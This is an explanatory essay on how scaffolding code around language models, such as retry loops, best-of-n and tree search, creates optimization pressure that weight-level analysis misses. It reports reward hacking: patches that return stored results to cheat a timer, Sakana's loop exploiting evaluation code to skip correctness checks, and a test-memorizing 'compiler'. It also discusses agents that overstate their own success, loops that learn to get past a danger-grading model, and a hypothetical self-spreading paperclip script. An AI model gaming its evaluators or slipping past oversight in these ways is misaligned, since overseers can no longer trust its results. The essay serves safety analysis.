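# Search and planning code around language models as a source of dangerous optimization

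## Language models, the code around them, and what an optimizer is

A large language model is a program that continues text. Products built on such models usually surround them with ordinary software that sends the model text and runs the commands it writes. Often the software also has the model attempt the same task many times, scores the results and keeps the highest-scoring one. This is a form of search, and searching for a high score can produce results nobody wanted. Much of the theory of dangerous optimization in AI concerns search that training might build into the model itself. Examining only the model would miss the search done by the software around it.

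### What one call to a model does

The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and running the model afterward uses them without changing them.

Text goes in as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a given prompt, the function assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A few lines of sampling code draw one token according to those probabilities, append it to the text and run the function again, until a stop marker turns up or the text hits a length limit. Lin, Sheng and colleagues (2024) write the probability of a whole output *y* of *N* tokens, given a prompt *x*, as

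$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where θ stands for the weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already drawn. So a prompt does not fix an answer. It fixes a distribution over answers, and one call returns one draw from it. Ask a model twice to speed up the same program and it will probably write two different programs, one of them perhaps much better than the other.

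A bare call also leaves nothing behind. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary for people who build with these models, describes the model on its own as having no memory between calls and no loop. A chatbot appears to remember a conversation because software pastes the earlier turns into the next prompt. (A lot can still go on within one call. Newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, and may try and drop several approaches on the way. That work belongs to the model, since no outside code chooses among the attempts.)

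### The scaffold

The scaffold is the code around the model. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, calls the word fuzzy but draws one useful line: changes to the model's internals, such as further training, usually do not count. Many engineers say "harness" instead, and *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, puts everything except the model under that name. The usual parts are these:

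- prompts, meaning the text that the code puts in front of the model at each call: standing instructions, the task, results so far;
- tools, which are functions such as reading a file or running a program (the model only writes a request in a set format, and the code carries it out);
- memory, in the form of files, logs or databases that hold results from one call to the next;
- an evaluator, which scores or accepts an output, and which may be a test suite, a benchmark script, a reward model (a network that training has fitted to predict ratings) or another language model;
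- control flow, the loops and conditions that settle how often to call the model, which outputs survive, what happens after a failure and when to stop.

Engineers differ about where the evaluator belongs. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that revise both their scaffold and their weights, lists a grader among an agent's components. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* puts grading in a separate "evaluation harness" that runs the tests and adds up the results. Either can be right, depending on how the score is used. A test suite only measures the work if it scores the finished result once for a table, but the same suite helps steer the work if code uses the score to choose what to keep or whether to try again.

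Lin and colleagues define "scaffold" more narrowly, counting only multi-step processes with tools. This definition is a poor one for safety purposes because it excludes some of the code that does the most searching, such as best-of-*n* (sampling many outputs and keeping the top scorer) and tree search over partial plans.

An agent is a model and a scaffold that together take actions in several steps toward a task. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single model call as the limiting case, an agent that gives one answer and takes no outside action. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes a model from a system, which combines one or more models with other components for practical use. Anthropic states that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model working together.

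### A program that must run faster

For example, an engineer might use a coding agent to speed up a program that takes 60 seconds to build a company's monthly sales report. The scaffold puts the program into a prompt and requests a faster version. A script then runs the company's tests to check that the new version still produces a correct report, and measures how long it takes. The scaffold repeats this process, perhaps adding the timing to the prompt, until the budget runs out. It then returns the fastest version that passed the tests.

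*Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 32 program-optimization tasks, has a score that fits this case:

$$r = C \cdot \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{T}{B}\right)$$

Here *B* is the original runtime, *T* is the new one, and *C* is 1 if the version passes the correctness checks and 0 if it fails. A correct version's score is the fraction of the original runtime it saves, so one that takes 30 seconds scores 0.5 and one that takes 15 seconds scores 0.75. A version that finishes in one second but produces a wrong report scores 0.

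In *PerfAgent*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built nearly this loop for real Python libraries. Their model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, writes a change and then issues a stop command, which would normally end the run. The scaffold intercepts the command, rebuilds the library, runs the relevant tests, measures where the time goes and calls the model again with the results, for up to five submissions. It then reports the fastest correct patch. On one task it kept the fourth patch, which was 5.87 times faster than the original code, over the fifth, which reached 5.85.

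Across the 102 tasks of the GSO benchmark, the average speedup rose from 2.5 times at the first submission to 6.4 times at the fifth. The model's weights stayed the same, so the gain came from code that continued the loop after the model signalled that it was done. Deng and colleagues credit the measurements that the scaffold fed back more than the number of attempts. Their loop also beat a rival agent that got five separate tries and a perfect judge to pick among them, so selection alone does not explain the gain.

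### Optimizers, inside the weights and outside

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by its mechanism, as a system that internally searches through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, policies) for elements that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A system can therefore produce good results without being an optimizer. A bottle cap, for example, holds water in very reliably, but it runs no search because its designer already did the searching.

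The speed-up loop meets this definition easily. Its space is the set of programs the model might write, its objective is explicit in the timing script, and it searches by collecting candidates, scoring them and keeping the best. If we count only the model's weights as the system, it may not contain an optimizer, but it certainly does if we also count the loop.

Training is also an optimizer, since it searches for weights that do well on a training objective. Hubinger and colleagues asked what happens if that search finds a network that itself runs a search. They named such a network a mesa-optimizer, and the objective that guides its search the mesa-objective. Programmers specify the training objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective happened to produce good scores in training.

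"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward there, so the reward doesn't favor a network that pursues one goal over a network that pursues the other. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may navigate competently to a red object instead of a door.

This is why attention turned to the weights. Training selects networks by their outputs, and those outputs agree in the red-door mazes, so anyone who wants to tell the networks apart beforehand has to look inside them. Hubinger defended the mechanistic definition on related grounds in a 2021 interview with AXRP, an AI safety podcast, arguing that anyone who asks how likely a training process is to produce an optimizer needs to know what an optimizer looks like.

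The 2019 paper also has an argument that training would tend to produce such networks. Suppose the world presents *N* situations that each need a different policy, and training has *P* units of optimization to spend. It can spend *f(x)* of them on a network able to do *x* units of searching for itself when it runs, and spread the remainder over all the situations. Each situation then receives

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

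As *N* grows, the first term shrinks and the second does not, so the searching network performs better in a varied enough world. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, which seems fair. A scaffold changes the calculation, because hand-written search code supplies some *x* without training having to use *f(x)* to produce it.

Hubinger and colleagues noted that the best chess and Go programs at the time combined learned judgments with a hand-coded tree search, and suggested that hard-coded search might reduce the benefit of search inside the network. Search outside the learned part therefore entered the discussion partly as a remedy for search inside it. They also warned that if the hand-coded search relies on a learned estimate of the objective, that estimate may still be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

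Inner alignment is the problem of matching the mesa-objective to the training objective. Outer alignment is the problem of matching the objective that programmers specify to what they intend. A speed-up loop with a hand-written timing script raises a problem much like outer alignment, regardless of what happens in the model's weights.

### When the score is not the goal

The company wants its report sooner, but the loop has only a number from a script, which is a proxy for the quality people want. Bengio and colleagues use the term "goal misspecification" for failures in which an objective is an imperfect proxy for the intended goal and leads to unintended behavior.

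Suppose the timer runs the program ten times on the same sales file and takes the average, a common way to smooth out noise. One of the model's versions does the full 60 seconds of work on the first run, stores the finished report and returns the stored copy on the other nine. Its average is 6 seconds. The report is correct, so the tests pass, and the version scores 0.9. A version that generates the report in 30 seconds on every run scores 0.5. The loop keeps the version with the stored report, but the company runs the program once a month on new data, so it still waits 60 seconds.

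That is reward hacking, which means getting a high proxy score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. It doesn't require a bad motive. Storing results is a respectable technique and would be the right answer in another program. NIST, the US standards institute, treats cheating in AI evaluations similarly. When deciding whether a measurement is valid, it considers whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model intended.

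Goodhart's law is the general rule that a measure becomes a worse guide to what it measures once people or programs select on it. According to AISafety.info, the law applies to scaffolds, and those that use more computation can perform worse because the extra optimization exploits the gap between the metric and the goal. In the sales report example, ten attempts may well contain only genuine rewrites. If the model writes a version that stores the result once in fifty attempts, a loop that collects two hundred will very likely get one, and that version will score highest. If the score tracks the goal even at its highest values, the same two hundred attempts just produce a faster program.

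Deng and colleagues encountered this with a simple loop whose only feedback was timing. They ran it on 100 tasks, using a script that timed the same workload repeatedly. The loop produced 62 correct patches that roughly matched or beat a human expert's speedup. Their detector flagged 18 of these as hacks, 14 of which involved stored results or other leftover state. When they changed the script to time only the first run and ran the loop again, flagged hacks fell to 3. The model was the same both times, so the change to the timer apparently removed most of the hacking. But the model wrote all 18 flagged patches, and another model with the same timer might have written fewer.

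The correctness check can fail as well. In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced an evolutionary loop around language models that wrote code for graphics chips, claiming speedups of 10 to 100 times. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reported that some of the programs turned out to be bogus after an outside user examined them. In a statement that appears in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company said the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. In the formula above, that amounts to getting *C* = 1 without having to be correct. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) proposes a much stronger check, in which the optimized program must carry the same machine-checked guarantee of correctness as a simple version. That would protect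 *C*, but it would not fix a badly designed timer.

The term "reward hacking" is easily applied too broadly. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) treats the tests an agent can see as the proxy and a hidden suite as the goal, and counts any shortfall on the hidden suite as reward hacking. One program, a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorized test inputs, clearly fits the label. Others failed the hidden tests because features that worked individually did not work together, and some of these failures look more like unfinished work than gaming.

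Suppose someone examines the weights behind the sales-report agent and finds no internal search or odd objective, and the model answers every question sensibly. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) uses the term scaffold-generalization for the assumption that an agent will behave as the bare model's answers suggest, and argues that this strong assumption has little support. An agent's inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing can all differ from those of a model answering a questionnaire. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that engineers revise the scaffold far more often than anyone retrains a model, and that an update can change an agent's tools or how its loop ends without changing the weights.

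A slow sales report harms nobody, but the stakes are higher when the same loop uses a stronger model and a more consequential score. Can a system optimize dangerously even if its weights, examined alone, do not?

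## Should safety analysis look at the weights or at the whole system?

The case for examining the whole system needs only a few premises:

1. An AI system does harm through outputs that take effect, such as code that runs or a message that reaches someone.
2. The scaffold decides which of the model's outputs take effect, and it supplies much of the text that the model responds to.
3. An examination of the weights, or of the model's answers to single prompts, shows what the model does in one call.
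4. So a system may do harm that the examination gave no reason to expect.

Few people dispute the logic, but researchers disagree about how much a scaffold changes the risk in practice and whether it raises or lowers it. Some think a system that gets its abilities from a scaffold is safer than an equally able model working alone.

### Three different claims

"Scaffolds matter for safety" can mean at least three things, and arguments for one often pass as arguments for the others.

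Scaffolds can add capability. If the sales-report agent gets a profiler, a tool that shows where a program spends its time, it will probably write faster programs. Anyone can check this by running the agent with and without the tool.

It can also mean that scaffolds add pressure on a proxy score. Raising the number of attempts from ten to two hundred adds pressure even if the company's report arrives no sooner. Comparing the outputs that the loop keeps with those the model writes without selection is a way to check for this.

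The boldest reading is that scaffolds create goals that no component has. An example would be a system that consistently steers toward a result that appears in no prompt, file or evaluator, and that the model shows no tendency toward on its own. The speed-up loop is an optimizer, but it is not an example because its objective is written in the timing script.

Clear cases of a system acquiring a goal that nobody gave it are hard to find, even in thought experiments. In a 2023 forum discussion, one participant described a hypothetical gym chain whose members can cancel only by getting through a confusing phone menu. No manager set out to trap anyone. The company tried many small changes and kept those that coincided with fewer cancellations. It was tracking cancellations all along and only the means came as a surprise, so the example is better described as pressure on a proxy score.

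### Search at the moment of asking

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (Millidge, 2022) gives a reason to expect that outside search can change behavior a great deal. The post contrasts two ways of getting a good answer. A direct optimizer searches for the answer when the problem arrives, as a chess program does when it explores possible moves before choosing one. An amortized optimizer learns beforehand how problems map to answers, then applies that mapping without searching. The learning takes a lot of computation, but each later answer takes little, so the initial computation is spread over many uses (hence "amortized").

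A reader's comment under Millidge's post puts the difference in symbols. For a problem *x*, a direct optimizer returns

$$g(x) = \arg\min_{y \in A} L(y),$$

where *A* is the set of answers that it can afford to consider and *L* is a loss, a number that is lower for better answers. An amortized optimizer returns

$$g(x) = f_{\hat\phi}(x), \qquad \hat\phi = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(y, f_\phi(x))\big].$$

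Here *D* is a collection of problems with good answers, and training picks the parameters $\hat\phi$ that make the function *f* match those answers best. The minimization happens once, during training, whereas in the direct case it happens again for every problem, and more computing power enlarges *A*.

The safety argument rests on the different limits of direct and amortized optimizers. A direct optimizer is limited mainly by computing power. With enough of it, the search can reach any depth, and the system's behavior can depart arbitrarily far from anything it did before. A chess program of this sort needs only the rules to become very strong. An amortized player has to be trained on millions of games, and its ability depends on those games and on how well the learned function generalizes. More computing power only brings it closer to the distribution of answers in its data, so its behavior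 in new situations will probably stay near its past behavior. Millidge gives the example of asking for a textbook from the year 2100. A model that has learned to predict today's internet has no such book to reproduce, and a better predictor would only better imitate people today guessing at one.

Training a language model to predict text is amortized optimization, while best-of-*n* and tree search around the model are direct optimization. One commenter predicted that people would build direct optimizers on top of amortized ones, in the style of AutoGPT, a 2023 program that called a language model repeatedly to pursue a user's goal. Another pointed out that the same reward model can be used in reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to write highly rated outputs, or in code that samples many outputs and keeps the top-rated one, leaving the weights unchanged.

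Search can produce plans that a model would almost never write in one attempt, even if each step is fairly likely. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and at each step the model has a one in ten chance of writing the continuation the plan needs. Code that samples whole plans and scores only the finished ones would need around 10²⁰ samples to find this plan. Code that samples 50 continuations at each step, with an evaluator that identifies the right one, has about a 90 percent chance of assembling the plan in 1,000 calls. Someone who tested the model without the search code would almost certainly never see it.

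The search in that example depends heavily on the evaluator. If the evaluator can't distinguish a promising step from a useless one, the search has no direction, and if it rates a wrong step highest, the search builds a wrong plan just as efficiently. Millidge adds that planning far ahead is hard in messy environments because small prediction errors grow quickly, which is why practical systems act, look at the result and plan again. Coding agents partly avoid this problem because they can run a program instead of predicting what it would do.

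Millidge's reassurance about amortized systems is weaker than the warning about direct ones. Millidge argues that if the training data give little weight to unsafe outcomes, more computing power should improve safety, and the main risk is that the model generalizes badly. But a commenter noted that developers can also use computing power to produce the training data. If a search finds unwanted solutions and they go into the data, the model will learn to produce them directly.

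The split between direct and amortized optimization also doesn't exactly match the split between scaffold and weights. In 2022 Millidge thought powerful search inside the network would be difficult because each pass performs a fixed amount of computation. But Millidge allowed that search might form across many passes, as the model reads tokens it wrote earlier, and described step-by-step reasoning in text as a basic kind of direct optimization in a footnote to the post. Newer models do a lot of this reasoning, so a system with a very simple scaffold may still be searching.

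The game programs that paired learned judgments with tree search mixed direct and amortized optimization. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, used a learned policy to suggest moves worth exploring and a learned value function to judge positions without playing them out. A language model in a tree-search scaffold often both proposes steps and rates them. Millidge expected the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly the intellectual range of a person) to be a mostly amortized mixture, but was highly uncertain.

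### A harmless model writes a script

In Millidge's examples, a programmer builds the search on purpose. Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), a story with commentary, describes a model that proposes the search without wanting anything.

The story begins with a text predictor that seems about as safe as one could be. It has no goals of its own, no memory between calls, and no information about the date or whom it works for. One pass through the network is equivalent to perhaps ten seconds of human thought. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it recommends buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, it writes a few lines of code that prompt a language model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for a program to carry out each idea, and run every program it returns.

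The owner reads the script and declines to run it. Veedrac then considers what might have happened if the owner had run it. The script might have crashed or placed many annoying orders. (As printed in the post, it would have done little, because a misspelled variable name drops each idea from the follow-up request.) Or one call to the model might have returned a note that the many programs were poorly coordinated and a suggestion to track the remaining time. Another call would then have had to rewrite the parent script to include this. Later versions might have spread to other machines on the local network, handled their own errors, recorded results in a shared database and finally shut down the less organized branches. By then, something that optimizes hard for paperclips would have evolved around the model without any change to the weights.

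As an argument, this comes to:

1. Training makes a model good at giving effective answers to all sorts of questions.
2. For some questions, an effective answer is a program that calls a capable model repeatedly and acts on its replies.
3. A model can write such a program without having goals, since it only has to know that programs like this work.
4. Running the program creates a system that searches for ways to reach a goal and carries them out.
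5. So the absence of goals in the model does not show that systems built from its answers will be safe.

The premises are fairly secure for the short script, which anyone who writes agents will recognize. They are less secure for the growth from script to swarm, which requires that most of the generated programs work, that nothing restricts what they can access, and that nobody notices. Each condition concerns the surrounding software and its owners, so an analysis of the whole system could examine them one at a time.

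The story also gives a reason to study the model. The owner easily refused to run the script, but Veedrac concedes that refusing might have been much harder if an intelligent agent had been working to get it run. Knowing that a model has no such aim is useful because the decision then stays with the person at the keyboard.

In the comments, one reader rejected the idea that agency and optimization power are independent. The reader argued that a system has to think while carrying out a plan as well as while drawing one up, so it is misleading to picture a clever planner producing a plan and a simple agent executing it. Veedrac replied that the system in the story does choose its actions one at a time. On this view, the ability to think of a good next action is optimization power, and agency is mostly a matter of carrying out that action.

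The reader seems right about feedback. When Deng and colleagues let a coding model work in a loop, they credited most of its improvement to the measurements it got after each attempt. Acting gave the system information it could not have had beforehand. This weakens Veedrac's clean separation but supports the conclusion, because if acting makes a system better at optimizing, tests of the model without its loop will tend to underestimate the two together.

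In another exchange, a reader questioned the claim that very strong optimization is dangerous whatever the target, giving the example of measuring a piece of wood extremely precisely, which outputs only a harmless number. Veedrac replied that the number is safe because it has so little room for anything else. Restricting output in this way is useful because a loop that can only reorder numbers in a list can do less damage than one that can write any program and run it with internet access, even if both select equally hard.

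### Does it make sense to call a model aligned?

A forum post from April 2023 argues for analyzing the whole system, on the grounds that alignment is a property of systems that act, while a model is only a function from text to probabilities. On this view, calling a model "aligned" is a type error, a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing. The post describes a series of systems built around one model. The simplest returns a single token, and the next feeds each token back in until it has a whole answer. After that come chatbots, programs with internet access and agents that run in a loop. Someone who concludes that all of these will behave well because the simple ones do must assume either that an aligned model makes every system around it aligned, or that people will only build simple systems.

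One of the assumptions is false, because people do build elaborate systems. There was less evidence against the other in April 2023. Someone had given an AutoGPT-style agent the goal of destroying humanity, which shows that users can supply bad goals, but such agents barely worked, as the post acknowledged.

"Type error" is also too strong a description, because some properties of a model are meaningful before anyone builds a system around it. If a model refuses to write malicious code in every context that testers can devise, this limits what any scaffold can get from it, although the finding is still an incomplete account of the whole system. The post's author accepted that training a model on human ratings might make good systems easier to build and bad ones harder, but considered the question open.

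Scaffolds are mostly prompts and ordinary code, so many programmers can modify one, quickly see whether it works better and publish the result. Others then copy and modify the versions they like. Later in 2023, Stephen Fowler argued that this process selects for whatever gets code copied, which may differ from what the programmers believe they are choosing. They will tend to copy agents that are efficient, powerful or surprising. If many of them want an agent that can follow an instruction to make as much money as possible, the surviving scaffolds will be those that pursue such goals effectively.

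Fowler's smaller example is more convincing. Suppose some scaffolds produce slightly overconfident reports of their own success. Users who rely on these reports will think those scaffolds are better and copy them more often. This can happen without anyone wanting an overconfident agent, and without the agent being aware of the competition. The evaluators here are programmers with limited time, and the proxy score is how good the agent looks to them.

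Fowler also suggested that selection might eventually favor agents that manipulate people or spread by themselves, but labeled this idea more speculative. The comparison with evolution is loose, because programmers read code, reject changes deliberately and work through far fewer generations than a computer can. Their choices can explain a bias in the scaffolds people use much more easily than they can explain an agent with goals of its own.

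### The argument that scaffolds are safer

Paul Christiano, founder of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, argued in 2023 that language-model agents are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. The center's evaluation team was testing such agents at the time. Christiano was comparing a system that uses a smaller model and a scaffold that breaks tasks into pieces with an equally capable system that gets most of its ability from a very large model.

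Christiano's first reason is that an overseer can see what the system is doing and intervene in many places, because its parts perform tasks that people understand and are connected by text that people can read. The system also takes steps that a person would rate highly as ways of pursuing the goal, so the model's estimate of what people would accept influences every step and can rule out a sub-plan they would find unacceptable. Finally, smaller models seemed to Christiano less likely to be deceptively aligned, meaning that they behave well in training while having a different goal.

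The argument depends heavily on holding capability fixed, which developers have no reason to do. When a better scaffold appears, they can put their largest model in it, and then the system has both the new abilities and the opaque network. A commenter similarly argued that people would build agents anyway and that a marginal improvement to scaffolds might be no safer than a marginal improvement to models. Christiano answered that a shift toward better agents and smaller models would still make the world safer at equal capability. That is probably true, but it leaves open whether anyone will make that shift.

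Christiano also thought that neglecting scaffolds was risky. If companies spend billions on larger models and only millions on agents, cheap improvements accumulate unused, and someone may later apply them all at once to a much stronger model. Christiano roughly guessed that speeding up AI by a day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, with anything from zero to 0.9 of a day defensible. Whatever the right figure, this implies that testing a model in today's scaffold can underestimate what the same weights will do in next year's scaffold.

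Serious reward hacking appeared before agents reached human-level usefulness, although Christiano had expected that the order might be the reverse. By early 2025, loops around language models were already exploiting flaws in their evaluators, as the Sakana episode showed, but agents still could not do most of the work that people do.

Christiano was right that agents don't need a measurable goal, since a person can tell them what to do. But people often want one because a score lets code retry all night without anyone reading the results. Once the code uses the score to choose which results to keep, as in the sales-report loop, the model's judgment of what a person would approve is only one influence on the outcome.

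### Goals written in English

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) developed a similar view in more detail. It describes a language agent as a model plus files of ordinary sentences that serve as the agent's beliefs, goals and plans. Its main example is a simulated town called Smallville, whose inhabitants all run on GPT-3.5. Code records what each inhabitant observes, then prompts the model to judge which memories matter and draw general conclusions from them. The model then writes a plan for the day and can revise it as things happen. One inhabitant began a day with the goal of running for local office and spent it asking neighbors for their votes.

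They claim that this design eases three problems:

- Reward misspecification. Researchers once rewarded a robot for the height of the bottom face of a red Lego brick, hoping that it would stack the brick on a blue one, and it learned to flip the brick over. Someone using a language agent could write "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" and rely on the model's common sense.
- Goal misgeneralization, the kind of failure in the red-door mazes. An agent that learned to open chests with keys went on collecting keys it had no use for. A language agent can read that keys are only a means of opening chests.
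- Uninterpretability. An overseer can read the agent's goals and plans in its files, even though the network that wrote them remains opaque.

Current models would almost certainly understand the English instruction in the Lego example, but the code around them can still select for the wrong result. Suppose a scaffold samples a thousand attempts and scores each one by the height of the red brick's bottom face. The selection code now contains the original reward function, and it can choose a flipped brick even if the agent's goal file states the task correctly. An overseer who reads only the goal file will miss this. The selection code is also readable, and usually much shorter than the agent's memory, so the argument from interpretability still holds if the overseer reads both.

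Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also estimated how much language agents reduce the risk of catastrophe. They began with four probabilities from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, each conditional on AGI and on the steps before it. They thought that language agents "very substantially" lower the first and third and "moderately" lower the second, and they tried out two readings of those words:

| Step | Carlsmith | Larger reduction | Smaller reduction |
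|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than equally able unsafe ones | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet inputs that cause them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| The power-seeking permanently disempowers humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The two philosophers offer these figures for concreteness, and they stipulate the reductions rather than measure them. All three reductions also depend on people deploying agents whose plans are readable and whose goals are in plain English, so they disappear together if people don't. Someone who gives even odds to that possibility and otherwise accepts the larger reduction would put the overall risk at about 5 percent, which is half the original figure instead of one two-hundredth of it.

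Some of the paper's supporting claims have aged badly. It argues that the model inside a language agent could hardly pursue a secret plan, because nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent. Scaffolds now routinely give the model a description of its tools. The paper holds up better when it argues that a model with fixed weights can carry a plan from one call to the next only through text that the scaffold saves, which an overseer can inspect. It is less certain that the overseer would recognize the plan. In 2023, researchers found that GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model sometimes explained their answers without mentioning the hint in the prompt that had influenced them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that agents would not receive biased prompts and that GPT-4 did not show the effect when they tried it. But an agent's prompts are full of its own earlier conclusions, which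 might influence it in much the same way.

Their proposed safeguards show how differently two scaffolds can use repeated calls. One safeguard runs ten instances of the model and lets an action go ahead only if all ten recommend the same plan. Suppose the model proposes a certain bad plan one time in ten. If the instances are independent, all ten will propose it about once in ten billion trials. A best-of-ten loop has a 65 percent chance of seeing the plan at least once, and will choose it if the evaluator likes it best. Requiring agreement pushes a system toward what its model usually does, and keeping the top scorer can push it toward what the model rarely does. (Agreement is no protection against a mistake that the model makes nearly every time.)

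Another safeguard is to have a second model grade each plan for danger. The grader is a fairly good alarm if the system stops when a plan fails and people investigate. Many engineers would be tempted to have the agent revise the plan and resubmit it instead, but then the loop starts selecting for plans that get past the grader. A commenter on Christiano's argument warned that an agent could end up optimizing against the model that approves its actions in this way.

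A commenter on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's forum post asked whether such agents could stay competitive. People hold beliefs and desires that they never put into words, and an agent that works only from text may plan worse without them. The commenter also asked whether, when the world changes enough to require new concepts, everyone must wait for people to invent the concepts, write about them and retrain the model. The published paper responds with the example of a mining submarine that discovers intelligent life on the seabed. The paper suggests that the agent could probably reason about the creatures under some description and might still go on mining and harm them, but that people could read its reasons.

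### Will training absorb the scaffold?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, gave the most serious reply to Christiano. He expected developers to get better agents mainly by training models end to end on long, complicated tasks. The model would then learn whatever internal way of planning worked, and this would replace the readable division into steps. There was some evidence for this view in 2023. AutoGPT performed poorly, and Habryka knew of no natural task on which splitting the work among separate calls beat a well-written prompt. Another commenter offered Voyager, a Minecraft agent that does worse when its designers remove parts of its scaffold, and Habryka accepted it as a good counterexample.

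Christiano predicted that the gaps between a model's snap answers, its step-by-step reasoning and its use of tools would keep growing. He gave a 50 percent chance that splitting work among separate calls would eventually help about as much as written reasoning does. On this view, end-to-end training would still produce agents whose steps look comprehensible. The competing forecasts are more compatible than they seem in the debate, because developers now train models inside their scaffolds and the models still write out reasoning and call tools. How faithfully that reasoning reflects the model's underlying computation is still disputed.

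Christiano's own plan also involved gradually moving some of the scaffold's improvements into the weights. Christiano told one commenter that the obvious approach was to use written reasoning and decomposition to get better results, then train the model to produce those results directly. To keep this safe, an overseer would reward an action for seeming sensible, without waiting to see the outcome.

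After absorption, the weights depend on what the scaffold selected. The scaffold therefore still matters to safety analysis, although some take its being temporary as a reason to go back to studying the weights alone. If the sales-report company collects the winning programs from its loop and trains a new model on them, the new model may store its answers on the first attempt, without a loop. Someone who examined the old weights would have found a model that did this once in fifty tries. If they examined only the new weights, they would find the habit but not learn that it came from a badly designed timer.

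## How to find the search and selection steps in a system

To find the badly designed timer, someone has to read the code around the model. Selection often takes up very little of that code: one line that sorts outputs by score and keeps the first can settle which of a thousand programs a company runs. A practical start is to look for every place where the system calls a model more than once on the same task, or compares two outputs. Six questions then describe each of these loops as an optimizer:

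1. What generates the candidates?
2. What scores or accepts them?
3. Which candidates does the code keep?
4. What does the model see of the score before it tries again?
5. Can the model, or anything it writes, read or change the evaluator?
6. What ends the loop?

Loops usually sit inside other loops, and each needs to be checked separately for search and selection steps. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found five basic kinds of loop, with 11 of the 13 agents combining several. In one of them, Moatless Tools, a setting controls whether the same agent code follows a single line of steps or explores a tree of alternatives. A reader can't tell from the agent code alone which one is in use, so the configuration of the running system matters as much as the code.

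### Best-of-*n* and voting

Best-of-*n* takes two lines:

```
candidates = [model(task) for i in range(n)]
return max(candidates, key=evaluator)
```

The model writes every candidate from the same prompt, the code keeps the highest-scoring one, and the loop ends after *n* calls. This is blind selection, because the scores never reach the model. It can only return an output the model could have written in a single call, but it can make the usual result one that the model writes only once in a thousand calls.

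Majority voting looks similar but has no outside evaluator:

```
answers = [model(task) for i in range(n)]
return most_common(answers)
```

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Tree of Thoughts* that voting only works when there are few possible answers, as in a multiple-choice test. According to Rombaut, the coding agent Agentless uses voting for bug fixes, sampling 20 patches by default and choosing one by majority vote. A vote has no test script to exploit, but it selects a wrong answer if the model makes the same mistake in most samples.

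The rule for choosing an answer can matter more than the number of samples. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 play the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For example, one solution for 4, 9, 10 and 13 is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it solved 4 percent of a set of 100 fairly hard puzzles in one attempt. A vote over 100 attempts raised this to 9 percent, while a perfect checker choosing from 100 attempts would have reached 49 percent. The right answer was often among the attempts but too rare to win the vote.

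### Tree search

"Tree of Thoughts" is an early example of a scaffold that selects among unfinished answers. One version works like this:

```
kept = [task]
for step in range(depth):
    options = [plan + idea for plan in kept
                           for idea in model.propose(plan)]
    kept = top(b, options, key=model.rate)
return model.answer(best(kept))
```

In the Game of 24, each step is one equation. The model proposes several equations, then uses a different prompt to rate each as sure, maybe or impossible. The code keeps the best *b* partial solutions and discards the rest. GPT-4 solved 45 percent of the puzzles with *b* = 1 and 74 percent with *b* = 5. Early pruning helped because about 60 percent of ordinary step-by-step attempts had already failed after the first equation. Another version extends the most promising partial solution until its rating falls below a threshold, then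 backs up and tries another.

The ratings go to the code and do not appear in the next prompt, but they still influence what the model writes because only surviving plans get a next step. A reliable way to distinguish a search with feedback from blind selection is to check whether anything in a later prompt depends on an earlier score.

Language Agent Tree Search, also from 2023, extended the idea to agents that act and observe the results. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods behind AlphaGo, in which the outcome of each attempt changes the standing of the earlier steps that led to it. Later systems search over whole programs. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a loop of roughly this form:

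```
while budget remains:
    parent = pick(tree)
    child = model(task, parent.code, parent.score)
    child.score = run_and_score(child)
    tree.add(child, under=parent)
    add one visit to every ancestor of child
return best(tree)
```

The `pick` step balances programs that scored well against programs that the search has barely explored. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, made this type of formula popular:

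$$U_i = Q_i + c\,P_i\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_i}$$

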